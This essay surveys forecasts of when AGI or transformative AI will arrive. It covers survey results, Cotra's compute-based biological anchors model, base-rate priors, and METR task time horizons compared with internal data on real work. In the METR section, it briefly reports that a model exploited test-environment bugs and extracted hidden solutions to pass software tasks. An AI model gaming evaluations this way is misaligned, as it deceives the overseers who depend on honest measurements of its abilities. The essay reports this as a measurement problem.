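| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

A change as large as electricity is still too small to count as transformative, so only levels 9 and 10 matter here. Experts give these levels a combined 35% chance, and superforecasters about 32%. The Metaculus crowd's median date is near 2040, which means it gives transformative AI about a 50% chance by then. This is probably the fairest comparison between the two groups, and it shows they are closer than the dates 2039 and 2050 suggest.

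Experts give a 35% chance that AI will have an impact as large as agriculture's by 2040, but only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference arises because the 35% is an average, which a minority of very confident people can pull up, while the 20% comes from medians. Panelists may also think that AI can transform society without first outperforming skilled professionals in every desk job. If AI sped up medicine, energy and weapons research enough, it could do so even while it was still mediocre at legal work.

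The Institute first asked this question in the summer of 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both then and about nine months later. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 as the most likely outcome in the first wave and level 8 by the eighth. But about three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

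### Company leaders and what each group knows

The heads of AI companies expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. In January 2025 they were predicting it within two to five years, according to 80,000 Hours. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, moved his forecast to 2028 or 2029 in October 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had hinted that the company's new Astra model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr.

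Company leaders rarely define AGI precisely, so it's hard to say how far these dates conflict with the panel's. Even if a system impresses its makers in 2028, it could be many more years before AI beats good professionals in every office occupation at a competitive price. But differing definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, since Portfolio reports that the median LEAP expert also expects much less progress in general than the leaders of the top laboratories do.

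Company leaders have the advantage of seeing the next generation of models before anyone else. 80,000 Hours thinks they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic, and guesses that they will be wrong by only a few years. But company leaders are also inclined to name early dates, because people who think AGI is 50 years away don't usually start companies to build it, and investors like to hear that it's close.

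But salesmanship can't be the only explanation. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was open to slowing the company's development, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for a slowdown. Those statements would be odd if the two men only wanted to raise money, although warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power.

Some researchers outside the companies now give similar dates. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the middle respondent expected it around 2030.

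This doesn't show that researchers' forecasts have moved by 12 years since the AI Impacts survey. The poll was small, and it required AGI only to match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, whereas HLMI has to beat people at everything, including physical work. The poll's answers are also a little hard to reconcile. About 52% of respondents said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe both that it needs one and that it is already here or will be within five years.

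Superforecasters have less to gain from predicting an early date, and they have forecast other subjects well. But skill at forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to an unprecedented technology, and many superforecasters know little about AI. 80,000 Hours describes two groups that both used the definition of AGI in Metaculus' main AGI question. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team with an exceptional forecasting record and a much closer interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030.

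ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which must explain some of the difference. But the Samotsvety forecasters had also chosen to spend their time on AI, presumably in part because they already thought it would matter a great deal. An outsider can't easily tell whether they expected AGI sooner because they knew more or because of that earlier belief. The same doubt applies to the company leaders and, to a lesser degree, to everyone who publishes AI research.

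## Dates calculated from computing power and from base rates

Surveys and crowd forecasts collect judgements that people rarely explain, but some researchers have tried to calculate a date. The best-known calculation is Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called the biological anchors report. Cotra treated computing power as the main limit on AI, estimated how much was needed to train a transformative model, and worked out when a developer could afford it. The median was about 2050, and Cotra moved it to 2040 two years later. Two similar models from 2023 gave 2036 and 2043. All these dates were public when Metaculus opened its question on transformative AI in November 2023, and they probably influenced the crowd, though it's hard to know how much.

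### How brains gave a date of 2050

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has published a guide to Cotra's method. It begins with the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a transformative model using the algorithms of 2020. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation had gone into producing one. The answer depends on whether one counts a single childhood or the whole of evolution, so Cotra used six estimates, or anchors, and gave each a weight:

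| Anchor | What it counts | Middle estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-like network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, but feedback takes up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
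| Long horizon | As for short horizon, but feedback takes up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is much higher than the anchors imply | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because it implied a substantial chance that a model the size of AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, would already be transformative.

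The three horizon anchors have most of the weight. They assume that the model does about as much computation as a brain for each second of experience, and that a network with more parameters (adjustable numbers) needs more training examples. The length of an example is hard to estimate. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This takes about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to run a company. Moving from one horizon group to the next multiplies the computation required for training by about 300.

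Cotra then projected what developers could afford, using three trends:

- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's annual output.
- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

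Effective compute is the product of computation and algorithmic gains. Forecasters measure its growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a doubling is 0.30 orders of magnitude. In Cotra's trends after 2025, spending adds about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and falling prices and better algorithms add about 0.12 each. The total is 0.39, so effective compute grows about 2.5-fold each year.

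Cotra set the chance of transformative AI by a given year equal to the probability, based on the weighted estimates, that a developer could afford the required computing power by then. The chance was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It reached 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Cotra thought the early figures were too high, because something else, such as regulation, might still hold up a developer with enough computing power. The late figures were probably too low, since researchers could find a completely different way to build transformative AI by then.

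### Why Cotra moved to 2040

In August 2022, Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Cotra had originally pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. The most important reason for the change was that automating most of the work in AI research now seemed to be enough, because the resulting AI could then help to build the rest. A model for one field can be smaller than a model for all of them, and it may need less training on long tasks because it doesn't have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. Cotra therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that something close to a language model scaled up to the size of a brain would be enough.

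Cotra also found that the 2020 report had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar could buy. At a growth rate of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, that correction alone moves every date about two and a half years earlier. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and AI had done better on some benchmarks than forecasters expected.

Readers found it odd that the new figures imply an average chance of 3.75% a year from 2036 to 2040 but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that developers couldn't keep raising their spending so quickly for long, so progress would slow if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. One reader accepted that progress would slow at some point, but objected that the figures only make sense if the slowdown is fairly certain to begin around 2040. Uncertainty about when it begins would make the yearly chance fall more gradually.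 The exact median of 2040 therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* on the same blog, Cotra wrote that the January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. Cotra kept the 10% for full automation in 2026 but considered it much more likely within three to five years. Automation by then would come well before 2040, though AI research would be automated before society is transformed.

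### Two models from 2023

Epoch AI's Direct Approach predicts when AI will reach human-level performance using scaling laws instead of comparisons with the brain. Scaling laws are the measured relationships between a model's training computation and its performance. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* explains the method. A language model imitates human writing more closely as its training computation grows, so a judge needs a longer passage to tell the two apart. Epoch extrapolated this trend to estimate how much computation a model would need to produce something as long as a scientific paper that passed for human work. It then projected spending, hardware and algorithms much as Cotra had.

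The Direct Approach gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI, with a 70% chance by 2050 but only 80% by 2100. Epoch's researchers described this as an extrapolation of trends, not their overall view. The forecast also treats imitating a paper as a stand-in for doing the research behind it, which is questionable.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's general approach but assumed that AI would speed up AI research before it could do all of that research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

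### A worked example

An example with single numbers in place of distributions makes it easier to see what drives these dates. Suppose, for illustration, that at the end of 2026 the largest training run is ten orders of magnitude of effective compute short of what transformative AI requires, and that the gap closes by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year (about 12.6-fold growth). The gap would close in 10 ÷ 1.1 = 9.1 years, in early 2036.

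Now suppose that the pace falls to 0.65 a year after 2030, perhaps because developers run short of money or electricity. The first four years close 4.4 orders of magnitude. The remaining 5.6 take another 8.6 years, so the gap closes in mid-2039. Other changes to the example give these dates:

| Change to the mid-2039 example | Gap closes |
|---|---|
| No slowdown | Early 2036 |
| Slowdown starts after 2028 instead of 2030 | End of 2040 |
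| Pace falls to 0.4 a year instead of 0.65 | End of 2044 |
| Gap is 7 orders of magnitude instead of 10 | End of 2034 |
| Gap is 13 orders of magnitude instead of 10 | Early 2044 |

The size of the gap is the most uncertain input. At 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, changing the gap by three orders of magnitude moves the date by nearly five years. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, a range that would take 20 years to cross. This uncertainty is the main reason that compute-based forecasts spread over so many decades.

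The growth rate can do more damage to the median, however. If one anchor is too high and another is too low, the errors partly cancel out, but an error in the growth rate moves the date for every anchor in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten argues that this is what went wrong with Cotra's forecast. Cotra and Davidson had been fairly accurate about spending and the price of computation. But they expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and Epoch's later estimate was 3 times. In total, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 above, presumably because Cotra expected a burst of spending before 2025.)

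Cotra's middle estimate was about twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Closing that gap would take nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold, so correcting the growth rate alone moves the date from the early 2040s to the early 2030s. John Crox got a similar result from a fuller calculation in 2025, when he put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model and the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

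Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. The estimate relied mainly on a paper that found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it is a broader goal that nobody could optimise for directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

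### What happened with superforecasters' inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of whom specialised in subjects other than AI. Some of the questions were about the price of computation, spending on the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of algorithms. As Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the Institute could therefore put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and leave the requirement unchanged:

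| Chance by | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% |

The median moved from about 2050 to about 2080. The Institute did the same with the Direct Approach, and Hadshar reports that the approach's median moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and to 2052 with the experts'. Spending growth made the most difference, followed closely by algorithmic progress. Epoch's range for spending growth was 34–91% a year, while the superforecasters' was only 6–11%.

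The superforecasters' inputs soon proved wrong. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch estimated that developers had already spent $60 million on one in 2023. Even at 11% growth a year, $35 million would grow to only about $530 million by 2050. One team had argued that training costs seemed to be stuck at around $10 million. The algorithm question also fit the model poorly, because it asked only about image classification. The 2080 date is therefore weak evidence about transformative AI, but it shows how much the model depends on its growth rates.

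It doesn't represent the superforecasters' own view either, which was even more sceptical. Asked directly after the tournament, they gave only a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. With their inputs, Cotra's model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by the same year, and the Direct Approach gave 53%. The answers differ partly because the models estimate when AI will reach a certain capability, while the direct question was about growth. But the superforecasters also gave a 3% chance of the same growth by 2100, and the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070, so they probably hadn't thought about these questions very carefully.

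### Objections to the compute models

Many critics say the computing requirement is almost unconstrained. Cotra chose the weights by judgement, and a range of 13 orders of magnitude could fit nearly any date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms but finds the method useful for setting limits. Even the evolution anchor, with its enormous requirement, implies roughly a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. That is a good reason to doubt that AI is certainly hundreds of years away, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 2032 and 2045.

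Astral Codex Ten points out that the result barely changes if one keeps only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. A horizon of seconds is presumably too short, because recent models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and they haven't transformed society. A horizon of years is probably too long, because people do useful research in jobs they hold for less than a year. This supports the middle of Cotra's range, although the middle still spans several orders of magnitude.

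Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the computation a brain uses is no guide to what a machine would need, and that if the current method would take until 2050, researchers would probably find a better one long before then. Karnofsky responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra hadn't made. Cotra's report estimates when developers could afford to build transformative AI by scaling up the methods of 2020, but doesn't predict that they will build it that way.

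Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but progress has come mainly from more computation and better versions of existing methods, as Cotra expected. The brain comparison matters less now because forecasters can measure AI that is much closer to the kind they are trying to predict. Lifland and colleagues estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder from how much AI already speeds up work, and separately from AI companies' revenue. These methods still extrapolate a long way, and the choice of model can matter more than new data. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the same group, put its median for full automation of coding three to five years later than *AI 2027* did, mostly because of changes to the model.

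The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model was mainly a restatement of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation. If that trend continues, developers can eventually afford any computing requirement, however large. Astral Codex Ten replied that the model is still useful because it estimates when they can afford it. Nostalgebraist also made a lesser complaint, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers, which turned out to be more important.

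Besides training computation, developers also need data, engineers and computing power to run the trained model. A reviewer of Cotra's report answered that someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can adapt the framework by raising the requirement and replacing the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. That works in principle, but nobody has figures for data as good as those for computation, so the forecast would become even vaguer.

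Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, estimated in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) that once a transformative AI model could be trained, it would take up to four more years to engineer and train it and for it to transform the economy. Hobbhahn also thought Cotra's forecasting model was overconfident because it used single values for the growth rates instead of ranges. This was a serious flaw because Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now treat as their median, and a realistic range for algorithmic progress would have made that chance much higher.

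### Seventy years without AGI

The base-rate approach uses only how long people have tried and failed to build AGI, without estimating how far away it is. The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that each year of research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and that before the first year every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After *n* years of failure, the chance of failing again in the next year is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

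AI research is usually dated to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes 70 years without AGI by 2026. Under the rule, the chance of another failure is 71/72 in 2027, 72/73 in 2028, and so on up to 83/84 in 2039. The product of these fractions is 71/84, which is the chance of failing every year through 2039. The chance of AGI by the end of 2039 is therefore 13/84, or about 15%. It doesn't reach 50% until 2097.

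*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) describes serious problems with this calculation. In 1956, Laplace's rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten years. That was too optimistic for such an ambitious project, and today's 15% is still somewhat too high for the same reason. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. If an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

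Davidson fixed this by letting the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule takes for granted:

- when serious attempts began
- what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research or a certain increase in the computation used
- how quickly repeated failure should lower the estimate
- the chance that the first attempt would succeed

The last of these matters most. Davidson estimated it by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals, including 11 major scientific and technological advances that took a median of 75 years. These comparisons suggested a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for the first year, with a central estimate of 1 in 300. Davidson called all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

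Davidson calculated about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, assuming a first-year chance of 1 in 300. After 70 years without AGI, the same formula gives 13/382, or 3.4%, by the end of 2039. First-year chances from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 give 1.2% to 7.1%. These figures are far below Laplace's 15%, mainly because they don't start from the expectation that AGI will arrive almost at once.

Counting years may understate the chance, though, because a year of AI research now involves far more people and computation than a year in the 1960s. When Davidson instead counted growth in researchers' total work, the central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. Counting growth in the computation used for the largest AI systems raised it to 15%. Davidson gave each of the three versions a weight of 30%, put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible, and adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI so far.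 This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with plausible ranges of 1–18% and 5–35%.

One objection is that this ignores nearly everything known about AI. Davidson imagines a forecaster, isolated since 1956, who knows only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. The 2026 forecast would be about the same if the best AI still couldn't write a paragraph. One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of Davidson's framework, called the approach "useless" because there is no clear first attempt to which one could assign a sensible probability. Davidson answers that the attempts are only a convenient way to spread probability over time. Models in which researchers must complete several steps in order gave similar chances after a few decades.

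That answers the commenter but leaves the larger objection, which Davidson accepts. The framework is meant to give a starting point, which people then adjust for other evidence. In 2021, Davidson thought its near-term figures were too high because AI was so far from AGI. AI in 2026 can complete a day's software work and prove major open conjectures, so the adjustment should now go the other way, and it could be large. Suppose someone starts with an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and thinks AI this capable is ten times as likely to exist in 2026 if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. The odds rise from 8:92 to 80:92, or a chance of about 47%. The factor of ten is invented, but any reasonable choice would matter more than the difference between Davidson's 8% and Laplace's 15%.

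## Dates from the growing length of tasks AI can do

Ajeya Cotra used the brain as a yardstick in 2020 because nobody had a good measure of how close AI was to doing real work. METR now has one, at least for software. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. This has been doubling every few months. If that continues, AI will be able to do software projects that take a person a year by about 2028 to 2031, roughly a decade before 2039. But AI is much less reliable at real work inside OpenAI and Google than on METR's tests. That could delay the date by a few years or by more than a decade, depending on whether the gap between tests and real work is growing.

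### How METR measures a time horizon

The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it, not the time the AI spends. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method, which has six steps:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal that a computer can check.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it estimates them.
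3. It runs an AI agent six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
4. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the agent's two time horizons.
6. It plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend, which gives the doubling time.

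A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To count as long, a task must also be a single piece of work. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault, is closer to what METR means by a long task.

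### The newest measurements

These are METR's 50% horizons for some leading models. The first five come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
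| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (measured) | at least 16 hours |

The doubling time depends on the period measured. On METR's original tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, on which the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current estimate for the period since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158.

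The doubling time is easier to estimate than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a consistent error in the completion times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might affect the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

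METR is also running out of tasks that the best models fail. It needs some failures to find the limit of a model's ability, but only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Lee reports that the range for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks above eight hours and estimated the rest. With so few long tasks, the results also depend more on the statistical method. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%.

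Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. The Decoder reports that the model's 50% time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated those runs, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

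### From 16 hours to a work-year

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches some target length is:

years needed = doubling time in years × log₂(target length ÷ current length)

Claude Mythos Preview is the best starting point, because METR has no reliable figure for a stronger model. Its 50% horizon was about 16 hours in May 2026. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, so reaching it takes log₂(125), or 7.0, doublings. At 129 days each, they take about two and a half years, which gives October 2028. Reaching a work-month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings.

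The 80% horizon is much shorter. The Forecasting Research Institute gives it as 3 hours 6 minutes for the same model, which leaves 9.3 doublings to a work-year:

| Target | 89-day doubling | 129-day doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month, 50% success | March 2027 | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| Work-month, 80% success | October 2027 | May 2028 | September 2029 |
| Work-year, 50% success | January 2028 | October 2028 | Mid-2030 |
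| Work-year, 80% success | August 2028 | August 2029 | October 2031 |

Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% adds seven to seventeen months to the forecast, and many jobs need a rate higher than 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result, but its logistic curve implies a rough figure. If the curve for Mythos passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3.1 hours, it reaches 99% at about four minutes. The 99% horizon would then have to double almost 15 times to reach a work-year. It would get there in mid-2031 if it doubled every 129 days, or at the end of 2034 if it doubled every seven months.

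None of these dates is close to 2039. For AI to reach 50% success on work-year tasks as late as mid-2039, the horizon would have to double only every 23 months from now on. That is more than three times the long-run doubling time and five times the recent one. For 80% success, the doubling time would have to be 17 months.

Many experts seem to expect a slowdown of about this size. In the spring of 2026, the Institute asked its panel when AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks. The record at the time was an hour and a half, so the trend pointed to 2027. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' answer implies that task length will double about every 18 to 23 months. At that pace, AI would also reach tasks that take a person a work-year in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

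Measurement errors have little effect on the forecast dates. The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ 24-fold, but that is less than five doublings, or about one and a half to three years of growth.

### The gap between tests and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), technology writer Ramez Naam objects that the horizons themselves are misleading. Naam compares them with internal data from Google and OpenAI. On real research work, AI reached 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. METR hasn't measured the newest models, so Naam estimated their benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability. The estimates were 41 times the figure for real work at Google (about six hours) and 33 times at OpenAI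 (about nine hours).

The OpenAI data come from two reports with the same main title. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how an AI system sorts researchers' requests by the time a person would need and judges whether the agent succeeded. The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finished the work unaided:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
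|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October figures are low for models that should have 50% horizons well above 12 hours on METR's tests. They also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

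Part of Naam's gap comes from measuring human time differently. METR times people who are new to the project and compares them to new hires or freelancers. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, this difference could reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about three. But the target would change too, because a METR work-year could be as little as five weeks of an expert's time.

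The rest is probably a real difference in difficulty. A METR task has to be clear enough for a computer to mark, whereas a researcher may ask for something without quite knowing what a good result would look like.

### Does the gap add months or decades?

Suppose first that the gap stays the same size, so that AI's horizon on real work is always, say, a 33rd of its horizon on METR's tests. It would then reach any given length later by a fixed number of doublings:

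| Gap | Doublings | Delay at 129 days each | Delay at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 33-fold | 5.0 | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 41-fold | 5.4 | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 2.3 years | 3.9 years |

That delay matters, but it is much too short to explain a date of 2039. Starting from Naam's figure of 16 minutes in October 2026, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a work-year, with 80% success, by spring 2031 at the faster doubling time and by spring 2034 at the slower one.

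Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a 100-fold gap. But he argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

The obvious reply is that OpenAI's success rates have risen quickly too. The rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and the rate for longer tasks nearly tripled. One can turn these figures into rough horizons by drawing a logistic curve through the two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale):

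| Success rate | March horizon | October horizon | Doubling time | Work-year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | Late 2030 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | Late 2046 |

Both sides are partly right. AI's 50% horizon on real work has been growing about as fast as its horizon on METR's tests, which means AI is getting better at long tasks. But its 80% horizon has barely grown, so it isn't getting much more dependable on short ones.

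However, the 2046 date is very sensitive to small changes in the success rates. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes, and its doubling time would fall from 19 months to under five. A difference of a few percentage points in an AI classifier's estimate shouldn't move a forecast by 15 years. Naam's finding of slow growth is better evidence because it uses the monthly data, but it covers only four months.

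An 80% horizon on real work may also lag because some requests are contradictory or need data that don't exist, so no AI could fulfill them. If 15% of requests are like this, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for this, but it's uncertain how large the adjustment should be. A human colleague would fail at some of these requests too, so 80% may be the wrong standard for judging whether an AI can replace one.

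The kind of work researchers delegate to agents is also changing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this could explain part of the improvement, since people may learn which tasks an agent can manage. The change could also hide some improvement. OpenAI's September report says researchers increasingly delegate higher-level work, so a four-hour request in October may have been harder than one in March.

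Naam's 16 minutes would have to double about once a year to reach a work-year at 80% success in 2039. This rate is slower than any trend METR has reported, but it lies between the two doubling times in the table above, so the companies' data don't rule it out. Annual doubling is the most plausible way to get from task lengths to 2039. Another year of figures from OpenAI would show whether it is happening.

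### What a long time horizon leaves out

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR's tasks don't involve other people or AI agents, few have penalties for mistakes, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Most office work involves all three. METR acknowledges these limits and found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. Agents also scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

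Witkin goes too far, since a model that can do a 12-hour programming task is more useful than one that can do only a four-minute task. In an OpenAI survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But a benchmark that tracks progress well can still be a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a whole job.

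Judgement is the most serious omission, particularly for forecasts that depend on AI doing AI research. Companies can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can mark the answers. They can't easily do the same for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

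*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes an experiment by researchers at Princeton and their collaborators that gave similar results. They took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The researchers who had written the papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, never fundamentally changed course, and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When they reviewed their own work and found problems, they mostly added caveats.

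Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the attempts, and they may have preferred their own approach. Still, too short a time horizon doesn't seem to explain these failures. The agents had time and money left, and a person with good judgement would have used both to try something else. If judgement improves more slowly than coding, forecasts based on the length of coding tasks will give dates for automated research that are too early.

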